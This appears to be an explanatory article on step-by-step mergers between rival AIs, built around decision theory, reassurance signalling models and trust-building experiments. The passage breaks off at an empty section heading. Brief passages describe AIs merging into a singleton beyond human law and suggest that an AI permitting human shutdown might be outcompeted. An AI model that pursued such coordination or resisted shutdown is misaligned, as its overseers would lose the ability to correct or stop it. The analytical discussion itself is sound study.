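# Step-by-step mergers between rival AIs and the problem of the last step

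## What does it mean for two rival AIs to merge step by step?

A merger between two AIs is a hypothetical way to settle a conflict over resources. Two AIs with different goals jointly build a third, called the successor, which pursues an agreed combination of both goals. They transfer everything they control to the successor and then shut down. Writers on decision theory and AI safety use the idea to ask how very capable systems might deal with one another if no court or government had authority over them.

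An AI that hands over its resources first in a merger is at the mercy of a rival that still has its own. A step-by-step merger divides the transfer of resources into rounds. In each round, both AIs hand over a little, and each can see what the other has done before continuing. People disagree about whether this makes the merger safer, and the disagreement depends on some simple game theory.

### The proposal of 2008

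Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or combine into one firm. Trading brings the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Combining avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff serve their own interests instead of the owners'. In *trade or merge?*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that two AIs face the same choice and argued that merging should look much better to them than it does to companies. Dai used "merging" to mean creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions, then transferring all information and physical assets to it.

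A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a higher number means that the AI prefers that outcome. An AI that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. If U_A and U_B are the two original functions, the successor maximises

U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula leaves w open, so the two AIs have to bargain over it.

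Dai's reason for expecting AIs to like this arrangement is that the successor has no private interests to keep in check. The two originals need to verify only once, while they are building it, that it will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, since an AI could show its rival one program and run another. (The podcast interview AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) deals with the more convenient case, in which every player is a program that can read every other player's source code.)

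Dai's follow-up of 7 September, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), showed that the weighted average was too narrow. Suppose one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Suppose also that a successor with equal weights would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that instead. It will always choose paperclips, because their expected value is 0.95, while a coin toss between the two projects has an expected value of 0.945. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would agree to a successor that tossed the coin, but a maximiser of a weighted average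 has no reason to do so. Two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may therefore be able to agree only on a successor that isn't rational by that definition.

Differences in belief can block a merger in the same way. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, expect 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The original AIs know this, so they would stay separate.

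*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) treats this second difficulty formally. It models two players with different beliefs and utility functions who build one machine to act for both. The paper derives a condition that the machine's policy must meet to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Such a machine judges each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and over time it gives more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. In the case of the safe, it could try both combinations and favour whichever AI had guessed right. A merger is therefore better defined by an agreed combination of goals, of which the weighted average is the simplest.

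### Why not fight instead?

War is the other alternative to merging, and it is unattractive because it destroys resources that the two AIs could have divided. Suppose A and B compete for 100 units of resources, and each simply wants as many units as possible spent on its own goal. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner. If A has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from war, and B can expect 32. Both would do better with a successor bound to spend 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's, or with any other split that gives A more than 48 units and fewer than 68.

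In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a discussion that the user cousin_it started on the forum LessWrong on 26 June 2017, one participant argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on how a war would probably end and divide the resources accordingly. Military strength would still affect the bargaining. An AI that could destroy half of what its rival values would get a larger weight in the successor's goals, without having to destroy anything.

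Another participant objected, citing the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states ever go to war when a bargain would spare both sides the damage. His two main explanations are that states have private information, which they have reason to hide or exaggerate, and that they face commitment problems, because one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. Superior intelligence does not obviously remove either problem. A successor with the bargain written into its goals would largely solve the commitment problem, but only once it holds the resources. Until then, each AI has to rely on the other to go through with the transfer.

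Dai's first message made a similar point with a different argument. Dai reasoned that if merging is as easy as it seems, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, one agent that acts for all of them. Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a utility function, and a trusted third party could verify and enforce the agreement. But this process might stop when only two groups are left, which is the position two rival AIs start in, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

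Much may depend on whether rival AIs can solve the problem of the last step. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on the same theme, AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post adds that an AI that lets humans shut it or its successors down seemingly could not merge with one that does not allow this, and so might lose out in competition.

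### Four stages and an objection

The 2017 discussion also contains a short description of how a merger might proceed:

1. The two AIs bargain about the design of a joint AI, over any channel they like.
2. They build it at a site that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

The participant who proposed this thought that neither AI would have to prove its rationality or good faith to the other, because the process could be arranged so that any deviation would help the opposing side. It is fairly easy to see how this might work in the second stage, where an AI caught tampering with the design loses little more than the deal, and its rival still has all its resources. The third stage is harder. The key word in its description is "gradually", which implies a series of steps, with both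 sides handing over some resources or control in each.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the fourth stage, a simultaneous shutdown, invites defection. If A switches itself off on schedule and B does not, A can no longer respond. B should have given everything away by then, but if it has kept a hidden reserve or has some way of seizing the successor, it faces one fewer opponent when that matters most. The reply to this objection was that an AI could devise a very secure merging process, and that humans need not work it out themselves. That may be true, but it leaves the process unspecified.

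The shutdown is an extreme case of an irreversible step, a concession that the giver cannot take back if the other side cheats. The giver can undo a reversible step or stop making the concession. Suppose A shares information by giving B a live feed from its sensors. If B fails to open a feed in return, A can cut the connection and has lost only what B has already seen. But if A gives B physical control of a data centre and B then cheats, A cannot recall the machines and has less computing power with which to resist.

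A step is irreversible when an AI loses control over what it hands over. If A lent B its hardware but kept control of the power switch, the step would be reversible. Some information is impossible to take back. An AI that reveals a secret military advantage to get better terms may destroy the advantage by revealing it, a difficulty that also came up in the 2017 discussion.

### Two games that look alike

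In a simplified model of a single step, each AI chooses between two moves without knowing what the other will do. It can concede, which means handing over what it promised, or defect, which means withholding its concession or seizing an advantage while the other side concedes. The outcome depends on how the AIs rank the four possible results, and two rankings matter here.

The first gives the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects, each of whom gains by informing on the other. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

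| Prisoner's dilemma | B concedes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B concedes, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by conceding. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by conceding. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 2 if both conceded.

The second ranking gives the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Other writers call it the assurance game or the reassurance game.

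| Stag hunt | B concedes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the two highest payoffs are swapped. Exploiting a partner who concedes yields 2 instead of 3, and cooperating with that partner yields 3 instead of 2, so cooperation becomes the better response to a concession.

This small change alters which outcomes are stable. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. In the stag hunt, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an AI that concedes alone drops from 1 to 0. But mutual concession is now an equilibrium too, because an AI that defects alone drops from 3 to 2.

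So in the stag hunt, an AI's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will concede with probability p, conceding brings A an average of 3p, and defecting brings it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Conceding is therefore better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, conceding brings 2p and defecting brings 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Evidence that B will concede can change A's choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, at least if the game is played only once.

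In a merger, neither AI can directly check which payoff table applies. A may know that it would rather finish the merger than exploit B, but be unsure whether B has the same preference. The payoffs can also differ from step to step. Cheating on an exchange of sensor data might gain an AI very little, while cheating at the final handover might give it control of everything.

One claim is that many small reciprocal concessions make a merger possible, because each side risks little at any one step and a rival's concessions, if they sacrifice enough, are evidence that it can be trusted with more. The opposing claim is that a side gains by betraying the other at the last irreversible step, which makes the step before it unsafe and, by backward induction (reasoning from the end of a game to its start), every earlier step too, including the first.

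## How can small concessions show that a rival can be trusted?

Since an AI cannot check its rival's preferences directly, it has to infer them from what the rival does. A concession is informative if a rival with the wrong preferences would have had too much to lose by making it. Game theorists call this a costly signal. But a sacrifice large enough to deter a treacherous AI may also deter an honest one.

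The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled this problem for states that mistrust each other. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy players can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the model's logic in detail before testing it in a laboratory. They offered their subjects the payoffs below, in dollars.

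### Two rounds and two types

Each player in the model is either a security seeker, who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who concedes, or a greedy player, who prefers to exploit. Each player knows its own type but not its rival's, and believes that the rival is a security seeker with probability t, which Kydd calls trust. To keep the algebra short, assume that t is the same for both players and that both know it.

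| What happens in a round | Security seeker gets | Greedy player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both concede | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects and its rival concedes | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It concedes and its rival defects | 0 | 0 |

The security seeker has the payoffs from the earlier stag hunt, and the greedy player has the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with both sets divided by three.

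The game has two rounds. In each, both players choose simultaneously whether to concede or defect, and they see each other's first move before making their second. The first round's payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, the stakes ratio. If α is 0.25, the first round matters a quarter as much as the second. In a merger, the first round might be an exchange of some computing power, and the second might be the handover that decides who ends up in control.

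Nothing follows the second round, so a greedy player always defects in it. A security seeker concedes only if it thinks the probability that its rival will concede is at least one half, the same threshold as in the stag hunt played once. If t starts below one half, neither player will concede in the second round unless the first round has raised t.

### The price of a concession and what it buys

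Suppose that t is below one half, that security seekers concede in the first round, and that greedy players defect. Each player's first move then reveals its type. Two security seekers who both conceded will concede again in the second round, and after any other first round both players defect. This is a separating equilibrium if neither type would do better by copying the other. Checking that means comparing what each type loses by conceding in the first round with what it gains in the second round as a result.

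A concession brings the same expected gain to both types of player. With probability t, the rival is a security seeker, who will respond by conceding in the second round. A security seeker that made the first concession then gets 1 instead of 1/3, through mutual cooperation. A greedy player also gets 1 instead of 1/3, but by exploiting the rival whose trust it has won. The expected gain is therefore 2t/3.

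The cost is where the types differ. Conceding in the first round costs a greedy player α/3 whatever its rival does. If the rival concedes, the greedy player gets 2α/3 when it could have had α, and if the rival defects, it gets nothing when it could have had α/3. A security seeker also loses α/3 if the rival defects. But if the rival concedes, it comes out α/3 ahead, because it values cooperating more than exploiting. Its average cost is therefore

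(1 − t) · α/3 − t · α/3 = α(1 − 2t)/3

which is always less than the greedy player's α/3. As Yoder and Haynes explain, both types suffer equally when a rival takes advantage of them, but only the greedy type gives up something it wanted by not taking advantage of the rival.

Greedy players refuse to concede in the first round if α/3 is at least 2t/3, which means that α must be at least 2t. Security seekers agree to concede if α(1 − 2t)/3 is at most 2t/3, which means that α can be at most 2t/(1 − 2t). Separation works between these limits:

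2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If t is 1/3, the window runs from 2/3 to 2. When α = 1, both rounds matter equally. Over the whole game, a security seeker then expects 8/9 from conceding in the first round and 7/9 from defecting, while a greedy player expects 7/9 from conceding and 8/9 from defecting. Since only a security seeker does better by conceding, a first-round concession proves that the player is one.

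The lower limit on the size of a concession, perhaps surprisingly, rises with trust. The likelier the rival is to respond to a concession, the more a greedy player can gain by faking one, so the concession must be larger to deter it. The limit is also a reason to avoid very small opening concessions. An AI that begins by risking a hundredth of what it will risk later proves its type only if trust was about half of one per cent to begin with. At any higher level of trust, a greedy AI would do the same.

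### Steps outside the window

If the first step is too large for the level of trust, security seekers will not risk it. With t at 1/3 and α above 2, everyone defects in both rounds, so two security seekers who would gladly have cooperated never recognize each other. This is called a pooling equilibrium because both types act the same way, which means neither side learns the other's type.

If the step is too small, greedy players start to imitate security seekers, though there is a limit to how often they can do so. At t = 1/3, suppose that every security seeker and half of the greedy players concede in the first round. A concession then comes from a security seeker exactly half the time, which is just enough for a security seeker to consider conceding in the second round. If more greedy players conceded, a concession would no longer win anybody's confidence, and they would have conceded for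 nothing. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which greedy players concede in the first round with some probability and security seekers respond to a concession with some probability. A concession is then only weak evidence of good intentions, and some security seekers who respond to one are exploited by greedy players.

When trust is high, a first-round concession can be uninformative. If t is 0.6 and α is 0.5, for example, both types concede in the first round, so nobody learns anything. Security seekers were already trusting enough to concede in the second round as well, and four times in ten the rival is greedy and exploits them. An observer who saw only the first round would think the process was going perfectly. When t is at least 0.5, the window has no upper limit, because a security seeker expects to profit from the first round alone, but the lower limit of 2t still applies. At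 t = 0.6, players learn something from a concession only if the first round is at least 1.2 times as important as the second.

As in a single stag hunt, mutual defection is also an equilibrium here, in both rounds and for every value of t and α. Kydd leaves it out of the analysis, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that players who trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on defection when a better outcome is available. That seems reasonable for two parties who can talk beforehand, as two AIs negotiating a merger presumably could, but it is an assumption about how they would coordinate, and the payoffs alone do not guarantee it.

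### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists, international relations theorists who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, raise an objection to this known as the Goldilocks problem. They argue that if a concession is safe enough for a nervous security seeker to make, a greedy player will make it too, to lull the other side until a better opportunity comes along. But no security seeker will dare to make a concession risky enough to deter greedy players. Concessions that only security seekers would make should therefore hardly ever be available.

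Kydd argued in 2005 that a concession of the right size always exists. Security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", so long as they choose suitable stakes for the first round. The payoffs used here give the same result. The upper limit of the window equals the lower limit divided by 1 − 2t, which is less than 1 for any t above zero, so the upper limit is always higher. The distance between the limits is 4t²/(1 − 2t).

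| Trust (t) | Smallest α that works | Largest α that works | Width of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 0.0004 |

So the window never closes, but its width depends on the square of t, which makes it very narrow when trust is low. This matters when the players don't know t exactly. Suppose two AIs believe that t is 0.1 and agree on a first step with α = 0.225, in the middle of the window. If t is really 0.08, the window runs from 0.16 to 0.19, and the step is too dangerous for a security seeker. If t is really 0.12, the window runs from 0.24 to 0.32, and the step is small enough for a greedy player to fake. An error of two percentage points in either direction spoils the signal. Kydd has shown that offensive realists are wrong to call reassurance impossible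 in principle, but his result does not refute their suspicion that it would be hard to arrange between bitter rivals.

The claim that the window never closes also depends on two features of the payoffs that a merger might lack. One is that both types lose equally by conceding alone. Suppose a security seeker that concedes alone in the first round gets −0.1 (times α) instead of 0, perhaps because it has kept nothing back, whereas a greedy AI has been preparing for a fight all along. At t = 0.1, the upper limit then falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, which is below the lower limit of 0.20, so no first step separates the types cleanly. This violates the condition in Kydd's central result that the trustworthy must be more willing to take risks.

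The other feature is that the second round is a scaled copy of the first. Suppose instead that a greedy player gets 1.2 for exploiting its rival in the second round, with everything else unchanged. At t = 0.1, the first step must now be at least 0.26 to discourage imitation, but a security seeker will accept no more than 0.25. Concessions could still raise trust somewhat, but they could not settle whether the rival can be trusted. This is a serious limitation, because the last step of a merger may well offer a prize out of proportion to those of the earlier steps.

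Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes similar points against the wider literature on reassurance, arguing that several of its usual assumptions make credible signals look easier to send than they are. Most of the signals this literature recommends to states, such as cutting their forces, leave even an honest sender more exposed to its rival and to third parties. A state that is weak but growing stronger also has good reason to cooperate for now whatever its intentions, since revealing hostile ones early would provoke opposition that could stop its rise. Its cooperation today is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. In a merger, the steps themselves might shift power if one AI can make better use of the transferred resources or more quickly replace what it gave up.

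Yoder also points out that the receiver of a concession often cannot tell which of the sender's goals lies behind it. A sender with bad intentions will give way on something it cares little about and present this as proof of general goodwill. An AI that hands over hardware it never valued loses less than α/3 by sending this signal, however much the hardware is worth to its rival.

### Starting with something the rival cannot exploit

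Some two-round models of trust have a minimum level of trust below which no security seeker will make the first move, and this appears to contradict Kydd flatly. The explanation is the size of the first step. These models play the same game twice, which amounts to fixing α at 1. Rearranging the upper limit of the window gives the least trust at which a security seeker will accept a first step of a given size:

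t ≥ α/(2(1 + α))

For α = 1, the minimum level of trust is one quarter. If trust is lower than that and the rivals must begin with a step as large as the decisive one, they will both defect. For α = 0.25 the minimum is 0.1, and it falls towards zero as α does. The disagreement is about whether rivals can choose how much to stake at the start, not about the mathematics, and it seems that sometimes they can't. Resources can be hard to divide, and an AI with a single data centre cannot easily hand over a twentieth of it. Very small gestures are also hard to notice and harder to interpret. If a state's missile force grows and shrinks from year to year, a rival may not recognise the scrapping of a few missiles as a gesture.

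Political scientists have recently proposed getting round this difficulty by starting with an act whose value to the side taking it depends little on what the rival does. Their examples are domestic reforms, such as releasing dissidents or relaxing control of the economy. Most of the benefits and drawbacks of these reforms are felt at home, and a hostile neighbour can do little to use them against the government. If governments that want to make such reforms are also less inclined to exploit their neighbours, the reforms are evidence about foreign policy too.

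The model can include this idea by adding one number, β, the share of the first round's payoff that is independent of the rival's move. On that share, each player receives what it would have received if the rival had conceded. When β is 0, this is Kydd's game again. A security seeker that is certain its rival will defect in the first round gets αβ in that round for conceding and α(1 + β)/3 for defecting. It therefore does better to concede whenever β is above one half, even though it does not trust the rival at all. A greedy player still loses α/3 by conceding, whatever β is, because it would do better to defect on the independent share too.

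Once β passes one half, therefore, the window has no upper limit, only a lower one. The first step can then be arbitrarily large without scaring off security seekers, which removes the Goldilocks problem. A lower degree of independence also helps. At t = 0.1, a β of one quarter widens the window from 0.20–0.25 to 0.20–0.57, which leaves far more room for error. On this account, deeply mistrustful rivals could begin with a dramatic act, whereas in Kydd's original model they would begin with a carefully measured one.

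The weak point of this proposal is that an independent act, such as releasing dissidents, may not reveal the preference it is supposed to reveal. Unlike giving up missiles, it does not directly reduce a state's ability to attack, and a government might do it for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Even an imperfect signal can help, though, and independent acts can also make ordinary concessions easier. If one of them raised trust from 0.1 to 0.2, the window for the next, more exposed step would be about five times as wide. For an AI, the nearest equivalent might be how it uses resources that its rival cannot reach. But it is hard to say in advance which uses a greedy AI would have to give up a lot to fake, and the proposal cannot be used until that is known.

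Trust-building can be lopsided when only one side can act independently. A security seeker on that side concedes in the first round, knowing that its rival will defect, and the rival concedes in the second round only if it has seen that concession. The side that goes first learns nothing from the exchange, since its rival would have defected whatever its type, so it must already trust the rival a fair amount. It can't trust the rival too much, though, because a greedy player confident of exploiting the rival later would make the same concession.

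### Raising the stakes over many rounds

In Kydd's separating equilibrium, a single step of the right size shows whether a player can be trusted, and the players can then stake the rest at once. A merger in many small steps looks more like the relationships that the economist Joel Watson has modelled, in which the parties start with little at stake and gradually increase it. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray.

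*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gives a version that is easier to follow because only one side is uncertain about the other. In every period a principal, such as a manager, picks a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent, such as a new employee, either cooperates or betrays. If the agent cooperates, both receive a payoff proportional to the level, and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays, the relationship ends, the principal takes a loss, and the agent gains x times the level, where only the agent knows x.

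Suppose a period of cooperation at full trust is worth 1 to the agent, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff one period later counts for nine tenths as much as it would now. Cooperating at full trust forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent whose x is 10 or less can be content to cooperate indefinitely, and Hua and Watson call this a good type. A bad type has a higher x and will eventually betray the principal, who would prefer this to happen early, while little is at stake.

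The principal can't simply try the agent out at a low level for one period and then jump to full trust, because a bad type can cooperate during the trial and betray later. Take an agent with an x of 20. If it betrays now, it gets 20 times the current level. If it cooperates now and betrays in the next period, it gets the current level plus 0.9 × 20 = 18 times the next one. It prefers to betray at once only if the next level is at most 19/18 of the current one, an increase of 5.6%. For an agent with an x of 12, which barely counts as a bad type, the limit is 1.9%. If trust grows faster than this, these agents cooperate until they can gain more from betrayal. A relationship that started at 5% of full trust and grew by 5.6% a period would need about 55 periods to reach full trust.

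Good behaviour in the early rounds is informative only if the later rounds are not too much more tempting, because a greedy player will make a small concession now if a much larger opportunity is coming. This is another form of the lower limit of Kydd's window. In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the agents with the most to gain from betrayal drop out first, and the stakes rise gradually to their maximum. If two AIs rushed their merger in a few rapidly growing steps, a treacherous partner would have a strong reason to cooperate in the early ones.

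But slow growth has its own credibility problem, because each period without a betrayal makes the agent look more trustworthy and tempts the principal to skip ahead. A bad type that foresees this will wait for the jump before betraying. Watson dealt with the problem in the 1999 paper by requiring that the partners never want to renegotiate their plan, and found that a strong form of this requirement selects one equilibrium, in which the partners start small. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines the equilibria that are most efficient for the partners, in which the types separate quickly, unlike under the renegotiation requirement. Hua and Watson let the principal revise the plan at any point and still find that trust starts low and climbs. In all of these models, good types can cooperate, however pessimistic the parties are at first.

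### Someone must prefer to finish

That last result holds only if there are some good types to begin with. In Kydd's model, if t is zero the window shrinks to a single point at α = 0, and there is no first step worth taking. Hua and Watson likewise assume that good types have a probability greater than zero. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), a study of how people divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, assumes that some people, though not all, will cooperate on principle if their opponent is likely enough to do the same. Small steps can help such players find each other, but they don't turn other players into good types.

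Hua and Watson's good types are trustworthy because the relationship has no final period. In the example above, an agent with an x of 5 is a good type because a future of cooperation worth 10 outweighs a single gain of 5 from betraying. If both sides knew that a certain period was the last, the agent would compare 5 for betraying with 1 for cooperating in that period. Hua and Watson assume that every agent, good or bad, would gain by betraying if only the current period counted.

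In the second round, Kydd's security seekers have nothing left to hope for or fear from their rival, yet they still prefer the payoff of 1 from cooperating to the 2/3 they could get by exploiting it. A merger that ends in a complete handover also has a final round, so the argument for reaching it by small steps requires some chance that the rival is this kind of player. Such a rival would rather complete the merger even if it could take everything and there were no later round in which to punish it.

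## How well does gradual trust-building work in practice?

An experimenter can create security seekers by paying people more for mutual cooperation than for exploiting a partner. Yoder and Haynes did this to find out whether people recognise one another's intentions as Kydd's model predicts. They recruited 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in the United States and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Each session had 24 to 43 plays of the two-round game.

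In each play, a computer paired the subjects and assigned their types at random. The probability of being a security seeker was one third, one half or two thirds, and both players knew which. The stakes ratio α was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, each player saw the other's move, guessed the other's type for a prize of 50 cents, and said how confident they were in the guess. Then they played the second round.

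Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. Three levels of trust and six stakes ratios give 18 combinations, and in 14 of them the model predicts that every pair of security seekers will cooperate in the second round.

### Right direction, wrong size

The subjects' behaviour followed the pattern that the model predicts. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, and less often when α was 0.2 or 2. At α = 0.2, greedy players conceded so often that less than 60% of first-round concessions came from security seekers. Roughly half of the players were security seekers, so a concession of that size was very weak evidence that a player was one. At α = 2 the share rose to nearly 85%, but many security seekers would not take the risk of conceding. The subjects seem to have understood the difference,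 because their trust in a partner rose more after a larger concession.

Pairs of security seekers cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their success rate peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. The best result in any condition was 54%, with trust at two thirds and α at 1, where the model predicts 100%. With trust at one third, 60–80% of these pairs ended in conflict when α was between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts that every pair will succeed when α is 0.8 or 1, because both values lie inside Kydd's window for that level of trust.

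Much of the shortfall came from security seekers who were too cautious. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which conceding in the first round was the better choice, given how the other subjects played. Security seekers still defected 43.4% of the time in those conditions. For example, with trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, they earned an average of 91 cents by conceding in the first round and 65 cents by defecting.

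The security seekers who defected when they should have conceded also learned less from a partner's concession. Their trust rose by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had conceded, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Risk aversion may explain some of this, but Yoder and Haynes think many of these subjects were assuming the worst, as offensive realists say states must. Behaviour hardly changed over a session, so practice did not correct the problem.

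Two AIs that calculated the odds correctly, and expected each other to do so, might avoid this loss. But unlike most rivals, the subjects had the advantage of knowing the payoffs and the exact probability that a partner was a security seeker. That probability was never below one third, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do at a trust level of 0.1, where Kydd's window is much narrower.

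### Does it pay to start small?

In Yoder and Haynes's design, a bigger first round also meant more money overall. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, kept the total fixed and varied only how much of it was at stake in the first period. Their 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin played 1,100 two-period prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. In each period, players could either pull x points to themselves or push 3x points to their partner. The two values of x always added up to 10, and the computer chose the split.

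| Share of stakes in second period | Equivalent α | Conceded in first period | Conceded in second period | Joint earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Starting small helped up to a point. Joint earnings were highest when the second period was between one and a half and two times as important as the first (an α between one half and two thirds). When the second period accounted for 90% of the stakes, more than three quarters of the players made the first concession, but hardly any made the second. This is what we would expect from Kydd's model when the first step is too small.

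Even the best split captured only about a third of the possible gain. Pairs earned an average of 32.7 points between them, compared with 20 if both always defected and 60 if both always conceded. In 232 of the games in which both periods mattered, both players conceded in the first period. Both conceded again in only 26 of these, or about one in nine, and both defected in 127. Everyone faced the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who conceded in the second period did so from a taste for cooperation, which mutual concession in the first period predicted poorly.

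In a follow-up, Andreoni and colleagues let the players choose the split. The players learned to start small, and they gained more from doing so than players did when the experimenters imposed the same split. This is mildly encouraging for two AIs, because they would presumably negotiate their own schedule.

A merger in many steps would need trust to carry over from each step to a slightly larger one. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this with 256 subjects in Beijing, whom they divided into groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and decided whether to contribute a fixed stake. If all four contributed, each got the stake back and the same amount again. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes. The main comparison covered 12 periods, and in the last six the stake was high, 14 points in most sessions. Three sets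 of 18 groups reached that level by different routes:

- Some groups faced the high stake from the start, and 16.7% of them were cooperating in the final period.
- Others played six periods at 2 points and then jumped to the high stake. Their success rate was 33.3%.
- The rest climbed from 2 to 12 points in steps of 2 before reaching the high stake, and 61.1% of them succeeded.

Six easy periods helped much less if a sudden jump in stakes followed. When the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, subjects whose stakes had risen gradually were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely than the others to contribute, but they became less willing once their new partners failed to contribute.

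This is the most favourable result for small steps, but the game was also the one most favourable to them. It had the payoffs of a four-player stag hunt, so nobody could profit by betraying the group. Subjects who held back did so for fear that others would. Small steps can evidently calm that fear, but the experiment did not test whether they expose a partner who is waiting to cheat. The subjects also did not know how many periods there would be, so they could not plan around the last one.

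### When gradualism hurts

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found that gradualism can do harm when some partners are treacherous. In the experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played a game in which a sender decides whether to trust a receiver, who then either returns the trust or betrays it. After each round, the relationship had a 75% chance of continuing. In half of the sessions, the sender could choose low, medium or high trust. In the other half, the only options were high trust and none.

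The experimenters ran four versions of each game. In every version, one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust. In the fourth, another three in eight were computers that always betrayed it. The table gives joint earnings on a scale where 0 means the sender never trusts and 1 means full cooperation in every round.

| Version | Gradual trust possible | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
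| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.266 | 0.314 |
| Cooperation earns the sender less | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Cooperation earns the sender less, and three in eight always betray | 0.130 | 0.012 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the baseline version, full trust was worth the risk if at least 3.8% of the human receivers were reliably honest, and the actual share was higher. Senders who could start low usually did, and gave up some of the benefits of full cooperation while they tested their partners. Receivers also tended to return high trust less often in the gradual game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that people who are tested may infer that they are not trusted, which puts off some who would have behaved well.

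In the fourth version, full trust was worthwhile only if at least 41.7% of the human receivers were honest. Most senders who could send only everything or nothing sent nothing. Small steps allowed some cooperation that would otherwise have been lost.

Two rivals with good reason to fear each other are more like the players in the fourth version than those in the baseline, so these results on balance favor merging in steps. The loss in the baseline also fell mainly on the receivers, some of whom had been profiting from betrayal, while the senders, who were the cautious side, earned about the same in both games. But the gain in the fourth version was small too, because even with gradual trust the players achieved only 13% of what full cooperation would have brought. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008), an earlier study that compared growing investments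 with one-off and unrestricted ones, also had mixed results.

### Osgood's plan for the Cold War

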